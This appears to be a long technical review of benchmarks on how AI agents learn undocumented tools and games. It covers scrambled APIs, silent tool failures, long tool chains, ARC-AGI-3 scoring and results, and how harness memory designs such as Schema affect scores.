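| Short problems, arguments undocumented | 0 | 86 | 95 |
| Chess programs for different phases | 23.5 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Chess programs of different strength | 24.9 | 29.1 | 100 |
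| Nine specialised search engines | 18.1 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| The same nine and a general one | 21.8 | 22.1 | 27.8 |

GPT-5 went from failing nearly all the short problems to solving nearly all of them because it had been calling the functions without any arguments, and the error messages were enough to correct that. When only a meaningless name was available, the editor stopped making changes after an average of 3.44 rounds, and GPT-5 reached 80%. Play2Prompt, an earlier method that tests each tool separately before the task begins, reached 44%.

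Across the benchmark, ToolObserver beat the earlier methods by 18.6% on average. On the short problems, Play2Prompt used 3.5 to 7.5 times as many tokens as ToolObserver because it explored hundreds of tools that the current problem didn't need.

This approach works less well in chess. With a correct manual, GPT-5 always picked the strongest program, but with its own manual it did so on only 29.1% of moves. An agent can detect a missing argument from one rejected call, but it has to infer a chess program's strength from the results of whole games, because a single move is little evidence of whether the program is good or excellent. GPT-5's own manual still raised its Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, from 1572 to 1756, though a correct manual raised it to 2341. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

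A manual can also be useful without closely resembling the official one. In the setting with only meaningless names, the manuals that GPT-5 wrote with ToolObserver led to much better performance than Play2Prompt's, even though they were less similar in meaning to the official documentation (0.44 against 0.51, where 1 is identical).

### A missing "#"

An agent that writes its own documentation can make mistakes in it. In *Learning API Functionality from Demonstrations for Tool-based Agents*, Patel, Jagmohan and Vempaty (2025) gave agents examples of each function in use instead of a description. The examples came from successful runs by agents that had the real documentation, on tasks set in simulated offices, shops and customer databases.

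Examples helped, but usually less than documentation. With five examples per function, GPT-4o completed 54.6% of the shop tasks, compared with 86.3% when it had the documentation. The agent completed 27.7% when it saw only a manual that a model had written from the same examples. The model evidently lost some detail when writing the manuals, most often about the arguments. It invented some and left out others.

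In the simulated office, examples worked better than documentation. OpenAI's o3-mini completed 41.5% of the tasks with examples and 24.2% with documentation. Patel and colleagues suspect this is because the test tasks closely resembled the examples, so the agent could often copy a call and change the details.

Every order number in the shop has to start with "#". Without it, the shop returns "Order not found", which wrongly suggests that the order doesn't exist. After some practice, o3-mini wrote guidelines for itself, and in two trials these included an instruction to remove the "#". The agent completed 10% of the tasks. When Patel and colleagues added a sentence to the guidelines explaining the "#", the success rate rose to 49%.

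The models in that experiment are old, and a newer one might notice the pattern by comparing the order numbers that work and those that fail. But the result is a reason to interpret *ScrambleToolBench* cautiously, because every wrong call in that benchmark produces an accurate description of the right arguments. An API whose error messages point to the wrong cause could take the same agent much longer to learn, even if it had far fewer functions.

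### Long chains of tools

An agent that knows what each tool does may still be unable to finish a job that needs many of them. In *AgentEscapeBench*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) built 270 escape-room puzzles to measure this. The agent has to find out which results to feed into which tools, and in what order, to get the final answer. New tools and objects appear along the way. The agent can inspect the tools, and error messages show which values are wrong, so only the procedure is unfamiliar.

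The puzzles contain 5 to 25 linked tools and objects. People attempted them under the same conditions as the models. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved.

| Linked tools and objects | People | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98.3 | 90.0 | 91.7 | 96.7 |
| 10 | 95.0 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 83.3 |
| 15 | 85.0 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 70.0 |
| 20 | 81.7 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 53.3 |
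| 25 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 13.3 | 43.3 |

On puzzles with up to 15 links, the best models perform close to human level. Beyond that, they fall behind at very different rates. The highest level has only 30 puzzles, each attempted by one person, so differences of a few points there mean little. But Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only four of the 30, a drop too large to dismiss.

The number of calls grows faster than the number of links in a puzzle. With five links, Claude Opus 4.6 used 13.1 calls where 9.0 would have been enough. With 20 links, it used 101.2 and GPT-5.4 used 213.6, where 36.6 would have been enough. Many of these calls were made before the agent had the results they depended on, or used the wrong results. At 20 links, only 48% of Claude Opus 4.6's calls to later tools used values from the right earlier tools. Yet it solved 86% of the individual steps, so the difficulty is mostly in passing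 results correctly from one step to the next.

Tests with short tasks may not show whether an agent can complete long ones. Every task in *ScrambleToolBench* needs only four of the 28 functions, so an agent that can identify all 28 in an afternoon of testing might still fail at a job that uses 20 in sequence.

### Silent failures

A command that has changed can still return a plausible result, such as a price in the wrong currency, so an agent has to notice the error before it can look for the cause. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared open and silent failures in ToolMaze, a benchmark with 400 tasks and 270 simulated tools. Open failures return an error message, while silent ones return a well-formed but wrong answer, such as a negative number of items in stock. Some failures go away when the agent tries again, and others are permanent.

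Even with a prompt that warned of possible failures, agents recovered much less often from the silent ones:

| Failure | Recovery when open | Recovery when silent |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | 81% | 28% |
| Permanent | 38% | 18% |

The average gap is 37 percentage points. With a temporary silent failure, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 5.75% of the tasks without the warning and 27.75% with it, compared with 77% when nothing failed. A single retry would have returned the correct value, so the agent mostly failed because it didn't suspect that the answer was wrong.

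Among the open models that Zhu and colleagues compared, a tenfold increase in size went with 17.9 more points on tasks without failures but only 4.9 more points on recovery. This is weak evidence for a general law because there were only six models, which came from different companies and were trained differently.

ToolMaze's harness also had a flaw, according to *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026). When a model requested several tool calls at once, the harness ran only the first but kept all of them in the record. The model could then act as if every call had run, which may have lowered some of the original scores.

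*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents fail because they can't identify a problem or because they can't repair it. Its benchmark, ToolBench-X, contains 1,106 tasks with five kinds of fault, but every task remains solvable. One kind of fault is a description that no longer matches the tool, for example because an update has renamed a field or changed a unit. The best of 12 models, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of all the tasks. On the tasks with outdated descriptions, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 51.8%.

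Tian and colleagues tested five models on a sample of 200 tasks and gave them a second chance after a failure. Ten more rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points, while a short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. The models could usually deal with the fault once they knew what it was. GPT-5.4 Mini, for instance, reached 52% with more rounds and 84% with the hint.

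All three benchmarks show the same weakness, though they use different tools and faults and mostly different models. Agents keep searching for a way to make their current idea work but are slow to consider whether the tool has changed. More time or reasoning mostly leads to more searching. A brief hint about where to look helps far more, so performance may improve quickly if developers train models to check for such changes.

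### From scrambled names to real interfaces

Toh and colleagues describe scrambling as a worst case, because undocumented software usually keeps some meaningful names. Those names would normally give an agent an advantage over the agents in their experiment, though a name that no longer described what its command did could occasionally put it at a disadvantage.

In other respects the scrambled system is unusually easy. All 28 functions only read or convert information, so calling them at random does no damage. The ideal of 47 calls depends on that safety, because it includes a working call to every function. On a real system, a careful agent would have to leave some functions untested or first check on a copy that they are harmless.

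The drift is also unusual. A moved function can be traced because it takes a name that another known function has just given up. Software updates more often add a required argument, change a format or retire a command. If all seven functions had received entirely new names, the old notes would still describe what the functions do, but not where to find them. The agents' failure to trace the loop is therefore good evidence of a gap in their reasoning, but it doesn't reliably show how many extra actions a real update would require.

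Three models already had perfect completion rates on the basic test when Toh and colleagues published their results in August 2026, so a better model could outperform them there only by using fewer actions. Because the functions behind the scrambled names are familiar, finding the limits of what such models can discover would also take a test with rules they can't recognise from training.

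## Games without instructions: comparing agents with people at first contact

*ScrambleToolBench* hid familiar functions behind random strings. The games in *ARC-AGI-3* hide more, because the controls have no names and the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People have also played these games for the first time, so agents can be compared with them directly. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%, on a scale where 100% means matching a human baseline. By December the best score was 81% in the standard set-up, and 100% with a harness that also preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

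### What a player sees

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, click on a cell or undo the last move. After each action a new picture appears, sometimes with a short animation, and then nothing changes until the player acts again. A language model gets the same grid and a short prompt explaining that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move.

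This is similar to the box with five unlabelled buttons, except that nobody has told the player to make the display show 12. The player also has far more inputs to try, because each of the 4,096 cells might respond differently to a click.

In one game, BP35, a key moves a figure one cell to the left unless a solid block is in the way. The figure rises when gravity points up, and clicking a green support removes the support. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 354 rules like these in the 25 public games, about 14 per game. Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy and introduces the controls without words, while later levels add rules or combine earlier ones.

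### Ruling out luck

A game measures learning only if guessing doesn't solve it, so the developers had software play at random for up to a million steps. A game failed this check if the software beat any level after the first.

Other software mapped the levels as graphs, in which every state is a point and every action is an arrow to the next state. This software can read the game's hidden state directly, whereas Angluin's learner is designed to build the same kind of graph without seeing hidden states. The developers used the graphs to estimate a random player's chance of winning, which they capped at 1 in 10,000. First levels can be easier, and on the first level of the game LS20 the chance is exactly 1 in 355.

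The games still differ from combination locks, because a player who presses a key and sees a block move has learned something even if the level is far from finished. Finding the goal is more like finding a combination, since the player gets confirmation only on reaching it, but the picture often contains hints. One of Liu and colleagues' participants identified a green endpoint as the goal about ten actions before reaching it.

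The developers then tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public, who made 2,893 attempts in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. The median attempt took 7.4 minutes. A game qualified if at least two of its ten players finished every level.

The final collection has 135 games: 25 public, 55 private for testing commercial models, and another 55 private for a competition. The private games are harder and share few rules with the public ones, so practice on the public games should be of limited help.

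### How the score works

The score, RHAE, compares the agent's number of actions on each level with the middle-ranked person's. If that person used *h* actions and the agent used *a*, the agent's score for the level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a maximum of 115%.

If the baseline is 20 actions and the agent needs 40, it scores (20/40)², or 25%. With 20 actions it would score 100%. With 18 it would score 123% if there were no maximum. The testers stop an agent after five times the baseline, here 100 actions, so a completed level is worth at least 4%. Without the square, an agent that needed twice as many actions as people would still get half marks, which the Foundation considered too generous. (The equation printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies the limit of 1.15 before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the text gives 115% as the maximum.)

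Later levels count for more because the first ones are easy and an agent can sometimes pass them by luck. In a game with six levels, the weights run from 1 to 6, so the first level is worth 1/21 of the game's score and the last is worth 6/21. An agent that matches the baseline on the first three levels and fails the fourth gets (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. One that finishes all six levels with twice the baseline's actions gets 25%. The scores are similar, although the first agent learned quickly and then got stuck, while the second was slow throughout.

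An agent's score for a game can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so being very efficient on some levels doesn't make up for leaving others unfinished. It can offset slow play on a completed level, though. For example, an agent that scores 115% on the first five levels and 75% on the last still gets 100% for the game.

This was not possible under the original rules, which capped each level at 100% and used the second-best person as the baseline. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one weak level therefore kept a player below 100% overall. The Foundation changed both rules within weeks of the launch. If the second-best person needed 15 actions and the median person needed 20, the new baseline raises the score of an agent that needed 40 from 14% to 25%. The large increases described below all came after these changes.

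RHAE also combines the actions spent on learning a game with those needed to win it. To separate them, the Foundation estimates the fewest actions that someone who already understands each game would need, and compares this with the best first-time play. In the same comparison, the box with five buttons took nine presses the first time and four once understood.

The online post *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose their measure to get a striking result. The criticism is fair for the human figure, because a game can qualify even if eight of its ten players fail. "100%" means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. The Foundation also left out people who rushed through the games without much effort. Someone who matched the baseline on four of six levels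 and then gave up would score 48%.

momom2 also argues that the score is almost binary, because it punishes anything below human level and hides anything above it. Models have since scored 8%, 50%, 63% and 81%, so it clearly can distinguish between levels of performance below the human baseline. The objection about the top of the scale has become more relevant, because a model at 100% has no room left to improve.

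### From under 1% to 100%

The first systems to make progress relied on search. The company Tufa Labs won a 2025 preview competition with three hidden games, using a four-layer neural network trained to predict which actions would change the picture. Its entry scored 12.58%, largely by trying many promising actions until some combination worked.

Language models did worse on the full collection when it came out in March 2026, but their scores rose quickly. The table shows results with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that a model saves. The July score comes from Zeng, Wang and colleagues' *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, and the September score from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the scores that the Foundation announced on 4 December.

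| Reported in 2026 | Model | RHAE |
|---|---|---|
| March | Grok 4.20 | 0.1% |
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% |
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

With the harness that preserves reasoning, Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5%, GPT-6 Astra 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra 100%. Training on similar puzzles may explain part of the rise, since the Foundation believes this happened with its earlier tests.

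ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This figure probably covers only the runs that scored close to 100%, because an agent that beat the median on 96% of all levels could hardly score as low as 62.7%. Astra described the games as compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track their state and plan its moves. This approach differs greatly from the broad search that won the preview competition.

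Astra took fewer actions than people did, but it cost more. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The people in San Francisco received $115 to $140 per session plus $5 for each game they solved. They tried about nine games each, so each attempt cost $13 to $21.

The payments also gave people a reason to save time rather than actions. Pressing a key takes almost no effort, and finishing sooner left more of the 90 minutes for earning another $5. Some of Astra's lead may therefore come from thinking longer before each move, like the deliberate agent on the box, rather than from learning more from each result.

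Thinking longer can nevertheless make a run cheaper. At medium reasoning effort in the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% and the run cost $48,090. At maximum effort, it scored 62.7% and the run cost $26,098, because it solved the games in fewer moves and so needed fewer model calls.

The ability isn't limited to commercial models. Tufa Labs won the 2026 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and its solution is open source. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* specifies that entries have no internet access during the test, so they couldn't call a commercial model. The score isn't directly comparable with those in the table, because the competition uses different private games and entrants could build their systems specially for them.

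### How people and models explore

It is hard to tell from action counts alone why a player made a move. A person who keeps pushing a block may be experimenting, carrying out a plan or sticking to a mistaken idea. Liu and colleagues therefore had people think aloud while they played the public games. They collected 144 successful runs by 64 people and compared them with public records of models playing the same games, mainly 119 successful runs by Claude and GPT models in purpose-built harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the labelling. The researchers checked 100 of its judgements about whether and when a player had understood a rule, and 97 were correct.

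People and models used similar shares of their actions to gather information. Liu and colleagues sorted actions by whether they pursued a goal, gathered information or did both. About 44% of people's sorted actions and 43% of the models' served at least partly to gather information. Of these, 49.2% of people's actions and 49.0% of the models' tested a specific idea. For example, one participant suspected that a yellow pattern caused teleportation, drew the pattern and checked where the character ended up.

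Liu and colleagues also found that people explored without a hypothesis more often than the models did, for instance by clicking on new purple objects just to see what would happen. This accounted for 40.6% of people's information-gathering actions and 10.7% of the models'. The difference may be smaller than these figures suggest, because another 35.5% of the models' actions combined several kinds of exploration, compared with 0.1% of people's. Up to 46.2% of the models' actions may therefore have involved some exploration without a hypothesis.

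People tended to describe the rules in less detail than the models did. Half of the human runs contained a rough description that left out details, compared with 14.3% of the models' runs. In the game TU93, one person noted that an enemy followed the player's path. In the same game, Claude described a patrolling enemy by listing five row numbers and a round trip of eight moves.

People and models both relied on past experience, even though the games avoid words and cultural symbols. People compared a game with something familiar in 25.7% of runs, and models did so in 21.8%. One participant took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, and one agent likened a game to peg solitaire. Models in harnesses built for these games recognised 7% to 11% of the rules before seeing them take effect, compared with 4% for people.

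After first seeing a rule take effect, people needed an average of 90.8 actions to recognise it, and models in special harnesses needed 24.4. This is weak evidence that models learn faster, because the researchers had asked people for detailed commentary rather than speed, and people don't say everything they have understood, whereas models write much of it down.

The same difference complicates the comparison of mistakes. Liu and colleagues found 593 false conclusions about the rules in the models' 119 runs, but only 15 in people's 144 runs. Each group later corrected about three quarters of its false conclusions. The models may have made more mistakes, or their runs may just contain more statements clear enough to check.

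An agent that recognises a rule may also not keep using it correctly. In the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra later lost track of 55 of the 221 rules it had recognised. With its reasoning preserved, it lost track of 4 of 132.

### Familiar blocks, unfamiliar problems

Agents may explore less when they think they already understand a task. In BuilderBench, an agent controls a simulated robot arm to build structures out of cubes. The arm's commands are documented, so the agent mainly has to discover how to make the structure stand. Ghugare, Narasimhan and Eysenbach report in *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction* that agents based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash failed the hard tasks but solved some easy ones with up to nine cubes.

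One of the hard tasks is a T made of three cubes, with two side by side on top of one. Each cube is 4 cm wide, so the centre of each upper cube is directly above an edge of the lower one, and the first upper cube tends to fall off. Turning the lower cube by 45 degrees solves this, because its corners reach 2.8 cm from its centre, while its sides reach only 2 cm.

Claude Opus 4.6 had three attempts at this task and kept a running summary of what it had learned. It noted that an upper cube with half its width unsupported was barely stable. But it then planned to put the cube back in almost the same place, or to start with the other cube, so that the two might steady each other.

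In another task, the arm has to place two cubes one above the other in mid-air, which it can do by holding both at once. Claude guessed that there was an invisible base, even though the cubes had come to rest on the ground in its first attempt. When that guess proved wrong, it used one cube as a base for the other, even though it wrote in its notes that this plan could get only one of them into position.

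Ghugare and colleagues conclude that the agents almost always chose the action they expected to solve the task immediately, and rarely acted just to learn. In Liu and colleagues' data, by contrast, models tested ideas about as often as people did. Several things could explain the difference. The BuilderBench models date from March 2026 or earlier, when models scored below 1% on *ARC-AGI-3*, so current models might do much better. Liu and colleagues' comparison also used successful runs, and at least one of the harnesses was designed to make models test hypotheses.

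The tasks may matter too. An agent in *ARC-AGI-3* can tell at once that it doesn't know the rules, but an agent stacking cubes may wrongly believe it does. Qwen seems to have made the same mistake in *ScrambleToolBench*, where it kept adjusting its search terms after a familiar command had changed. If this explanation is right, an undocumented machine that resembles a known one could cause an agent more trouble than one that looks completely unfamiliar.

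### From games to real controls

Delays and mistakes matter less in the games than on most machines. An agent can take any amount of time over a move, whereas a crane's load keeps swinging while the operator decides what to do. Many games have an undo button, and people could restart a level at any time.

Like the query counts in learning theory, RHAE gives a disastrous action the same weight as a harmless one. The Foundation argues that fewer actions mean less exposure to danger. That is often true, but an agent can also save actions by taking risks that a careful engineer would avoid.

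The games also come close to the conditions under which, according to learning theory, an agent needs few trials to learn. The developers check that recorded games replay exactly, so the same actions lead to the same results. According to Liu and colleagues, players can work out many of the rules from local changes they see directly. A boiler, by contrast, may respond several minutes after someone turns a valve, and the reading may be wrong. Real machines also don't usually come with a series of levels that introduces their functions one at a time.

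In other respects, real controls are easier. They usually have labels and resemble other controls, and the agent normally knows what it is supposed to achieve. Models that score close to 100% on *ARC-AGI-3* can manage without labels, familiar controls or a stated goal, so they could probably learn a simple device that tolerates mistakes quickly without a manual. The scores are much weaker evidence about a device that is slow, noisy or easy to break.

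Liu and colleagues suggest that future tests include hidden states, random outcomes and delayed effects, which would make them more like such devices. The Foundation hopes to launch its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027. Faisal says it will instead concentrate on tasks that require new ideas.

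## The same model with different memory and supporting software

On the private games of *ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can still remember when it chooses its next move. Much of an agent's apparent learning speed can therefore depend on software outside the model.

### What Astra kept between moves

ARC Prize calls the two set-ups the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model developer's memory features. It preserves the model's private reasoning from earlier moves, in a form outsiders can't read, and condenses the history when it gets long.

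Suppose an agent presses the third button on the unlabelled box and the display goes from 0 to 5. Its note might read "button 3: 0 to 5". It may also have reasoned that the button could either add 5 or set the display to 5, and that a second press would show which. If it keeps only the note, it has to work this out again.

ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort:

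| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At equal effort, the gap between the harnesses ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 60 at medium. ARC Prize runs each setting once, so the small differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little.

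Higher effort cost less because the agent made fewer moves, which more than offset the extra reasoning on each one. For example, 300 moves at 20 cents cost $60, while 100 moves at 40 cents cost $40. Failed levels are especially expensive because the agent keeps playing until it reaches the action limit. In the Provider Adapter, Astra solved almost everything at every effort level, so there were few wasted moves to save and the cost hardly changed.

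The Provider Adapter also made Astra more efficient. Across the 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

Preserved reasoning may be only part of the explanation. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra still scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none". At that setting, a model should have little private reasoning to preserve. How the harness keeps and condenses the history probably matters too, and the model may have written some of its plans in its visible replies.

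### Two settings on GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI had found a similar effect in an earlier model. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% with two settings turned on. With the settings on, Sol also wrote only about a sixth as many tokens.

The first setting, retained reasoning, keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation. OpenAI trains its models to work this way, but the official harness discarded the reasoning after each action. Sol could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves. With the setting on, it spent less time thinking before each move because it didn't have to work out the game again.

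The second setting, compaction, deals with the limit on how much text a model can read at once. The official harness dropped the oldest messages when the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, at most 42 pictures fit. If Sol had seen a rule in action 50 moves earlier, the messages showing it could therefore be gone. With compaction, the model gets a summary of the older messages instead.

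OpenAI reported only the combined effect of the settings, not how much each contributed. Even with them, Sol scored below the average human tester, whose score OpenAI estimates at 48%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 scored in the official harness, although Sol's score comes from the public games and Opus 5's from private ones. Sol's official scores were 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones. The Foundation's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as harder, while ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public ones as harder than the private set it uses for commercial models.

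### Writing the rules as a program

An agent that remembers its reasoning can still misread it or fail to notice a contradiction. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the model instead writes what it has learned as a program that the harness can run and test.

The program *P* takes the current picture *o*, an action *a*, and an internal state *z*, which holds anything the picture doesn't show. It returns a prediction of the next picture and an updated internal state:

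*P*(*z*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = (predicted *o*ₜ₊₁, *z*ₜ₊₁)

The harness then replays every recorded action through the program and lists the wrong predictions. In the game LS20, for example, the player carries a key that changes colour at a certain spot. A program without this rule predicts that the key stays orange when the key actually turns blue. The harness reports that 138 of 139 predictions were right and identifies the wrong one. After the model adds the rule, the program gets all 139 right in the next replay.

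The program can now serve as a simulator. The model chooses a target, such as the end of the level or a situation where it can test a doubtful rule, and uses the program to search for a route there. On the same level of LS20, the search covered 795 distinct states and found a 15-step route without using any moves in the game.

Finally, the harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. While they match, it continues without calling the model. At the first mismatch, it cancels the rest of the plan and sends the unexpected result to the model.

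These mismatches serve the same purpose as the counterexamples in Angluin's method, but no teacher confirms the final guess, so a program that reproduces the whole history can still be wrong about a situation that hasn't come up yet.

### What each part of Schema adds

Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with two coding harnesses, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on the 25 public games. In both harnesses, a model can keep notes and run its own code.

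| Model | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

In the official harness, these models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%. An ordinary coding harness therefore accounts for about half of the total gain. With Schema, Fable 5 finished all 183 levels in 9,835 actions, or 57% of the human baseline.

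Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to find out which ones matter. They ran these tests with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the most actions in the human baseline.

| Version | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Complete Schema | 72.9% |
| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| No checking while a plan runs | 52.4% |

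The order of these results is not fully reliable. The same model with the complete Schema averaged 72.9% in the table but 84.8% on the same ten games in the main evaluation. This 12-point difference is larger than the one from removing the replay, so chance or some difference in set-up affects scores as much as removing some of the parts does.

In the game AR25, Opus 4.8 without the replay changed a rule to explain the third level, and its program then correctly predicted only one of 16 recorded moves on the first level, down from all 16. An agent can also know the rules of a tool and still use it inefficiently. In the game LS20, the model's program passed all 252 checks when it reached the fifth level, but without the search the model worked out the route by hand and used 233 actions instead of 65.

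The check during execution addresses agents' tendency to keep acting on outdated beliefs, which hurt them in *ScrambleToolBench*. On another level of LS20, the version without this check planned 43 actions on the assumption that it could use refuelling stations twice. The station disappeared on the first action, contradicting this assumption, but the agent carried out the other 42 actions anyway and ran out of energy. Across the ten games, 58% of this version's actions came after a prediction in the same plan had failed.

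However, Schema would only partly handle tools that change, because Zeng and colleagues assume that the rules stay fixed. If an update changed a command, the harness would stop at the first unexpected result, but a program that described the new behaviour would fail on records from before the update. The model would have to write a program that specified when the command changed.

### Fewer lives lost and longer memory

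Two other benchmarks, both run with GPT-6 Astra, test whether the approach works outside *ARC-AGI-3*. DiG-bench consists of text games with hidden rules and limited lives. In one game, the player can test strings of letters without risking a life, and then has to classify new strings in a quiz, losing a life for each mistake. Astra first guessed that the accepted strings end in "a". After 12 tests it had worked out that they contain more a's than b's, and it answered all eight quiz questions correctly.

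The table gives the average number of games won out of 21, over three runs:

| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| High | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 18.0 | 20.3 |

The perfect score in the study's abstract came from one run at maximum effort. In the main comparison at medium effort, Schema also cut lives lost from 96 to 34, which matters for machines that a mistake can damage. Across all effort settings, Schema cost an average of $3.40 per completed level, compared with $4.00 for the basic harness.

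The other benchmark, MazeBench, is a single large world with 256 rooms and 100 gems. After 10,000 actions, Astra had visited 95 rooms in both Codex and Schema. Over the next 10,000, it visited 18 more rooms and collected five more gems in Codex, compared with 38 more rooms and 13 more gems in Schema. Schema's advantage grew as there was more to remember, although this compares only one run in each.

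In one room, Astra learned that the player slides on ice until something stops it. Almost 25,000 actions later, after the harness had condensed the history at least 35 times, the agent used the same rule in a different room. It planned a 38-step route to a gem, and every step went as predicted.

Schema ended its run with 33 gems in 27,819 actions. The top 50 people on the leaderboard collected a median of 29 gems and used an average of 65,876 actions, but the best eight each collected at least 77 gems.

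### High scores without a written set of rules

Other harnesses have reached similar scores on *ARC-AGI-3* without being built entirely around a program that encodes the rules. One is AVO (Agentic Variation Operators), which NVIDIA (2026) originally developed to speed up the small programs that run on its graphics chips. In one seven-day run, the agent explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 successive versions of a program. The agent's memory holds earlier attempts, their results and the reasoning behind them. A supervisor watches for signs that the agent is stuck and can direct it to a different approach.

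NVIDIA's engineers connected this agent to the public games, using Claude Opus 5 as the model. AVO completed all 183 levels in 6,624 actions, about 39% of the human baseline, and scored 100%. VISTA, another harness in which the model plays directly, needed 7,542 actions with the same model.

NVIDIA's headline comparison, between this 100% and the roughly 30% that ARC Prize measured for Opus 5, is less informative. NVIDIA warns that the difference doesn't measure AVO's contribution. The reasoning setting and much of the evaluation set-up differed, and ARC Prize's score comes from private games.

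Opus 5 may also have encountered the public games in training. Zeng and colleagues list its training data as running to May 2026, two months after the games came out. The models they tested on *ARC-AGI-3* have data only up to January or February, so they are less likely to have seen the games. The developers of any harness could still have adjusted it to suit the public games.

Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands Agents, a general toolkit for building agents, its developers report. The toolkit uses an idea from PRO-LONG, a system that stores the full history in an external log and retrieves only the relevant parts. PRO-LONG reached scores comparable to those of Schema and a similar system, WorldModeler, with about 17% to 24% as many billed tokens. An agent can therefore reach the top of the scale without a complete program of the rules, and do so more cheaply. All these designs let the agent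 use what it learned much earlier.

### Perception as a possible bottleneck

In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) argues that agents fail mainly because they misread the picture, not because they plan badly. Banwait's agent, Sarbloh, uses an open model on a single graphics card. Before the model sees a picture, ordinary code identifies the objects in it and calculates how they relate, for example that the player can reach an object in six steps.

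Sarbloh presents such calculations as facts, and any claim about an object's purpose as a guess, along with a way to test it. For example, it might assign 80% confidence to a certain square being the player, and suggest pressing an arrow key to see whether the square moves. This caution makes sense because, on 23 games that Banwait hadn't used to develop the system, the code read every grid correctly but identified the player in only 6 of 14 keyboard games.

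The largest difference was on the first level of LS20, where Gemini 3.1 Pro failed after 200 to 300 actions when it received the grid as numbers. It completed the level in 12 to 24 actions with a picture, 12 with a picture and a description, and six when it could also write code. But Banwait ran each version only once, and the last improvement came from a tool rather than better perception.

In a second test, Banwait graded descriptions of two opening screens on how much they conveyed about the game. The score rose from 3 points out of 28 with the original text format to 25 with the best new one, which also used 89% fewer tokens. But Banwait had developed the formats on the same two screens and knew which format was which when grading.

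Banwait also attributes 72% of the points Sarbloh lost on the public games to misperception, because Sarbloh lost them on levels it never finished. But an agent can fail a level for other reasons, and about half of all the lost points came from levels Sarbloh never reached.

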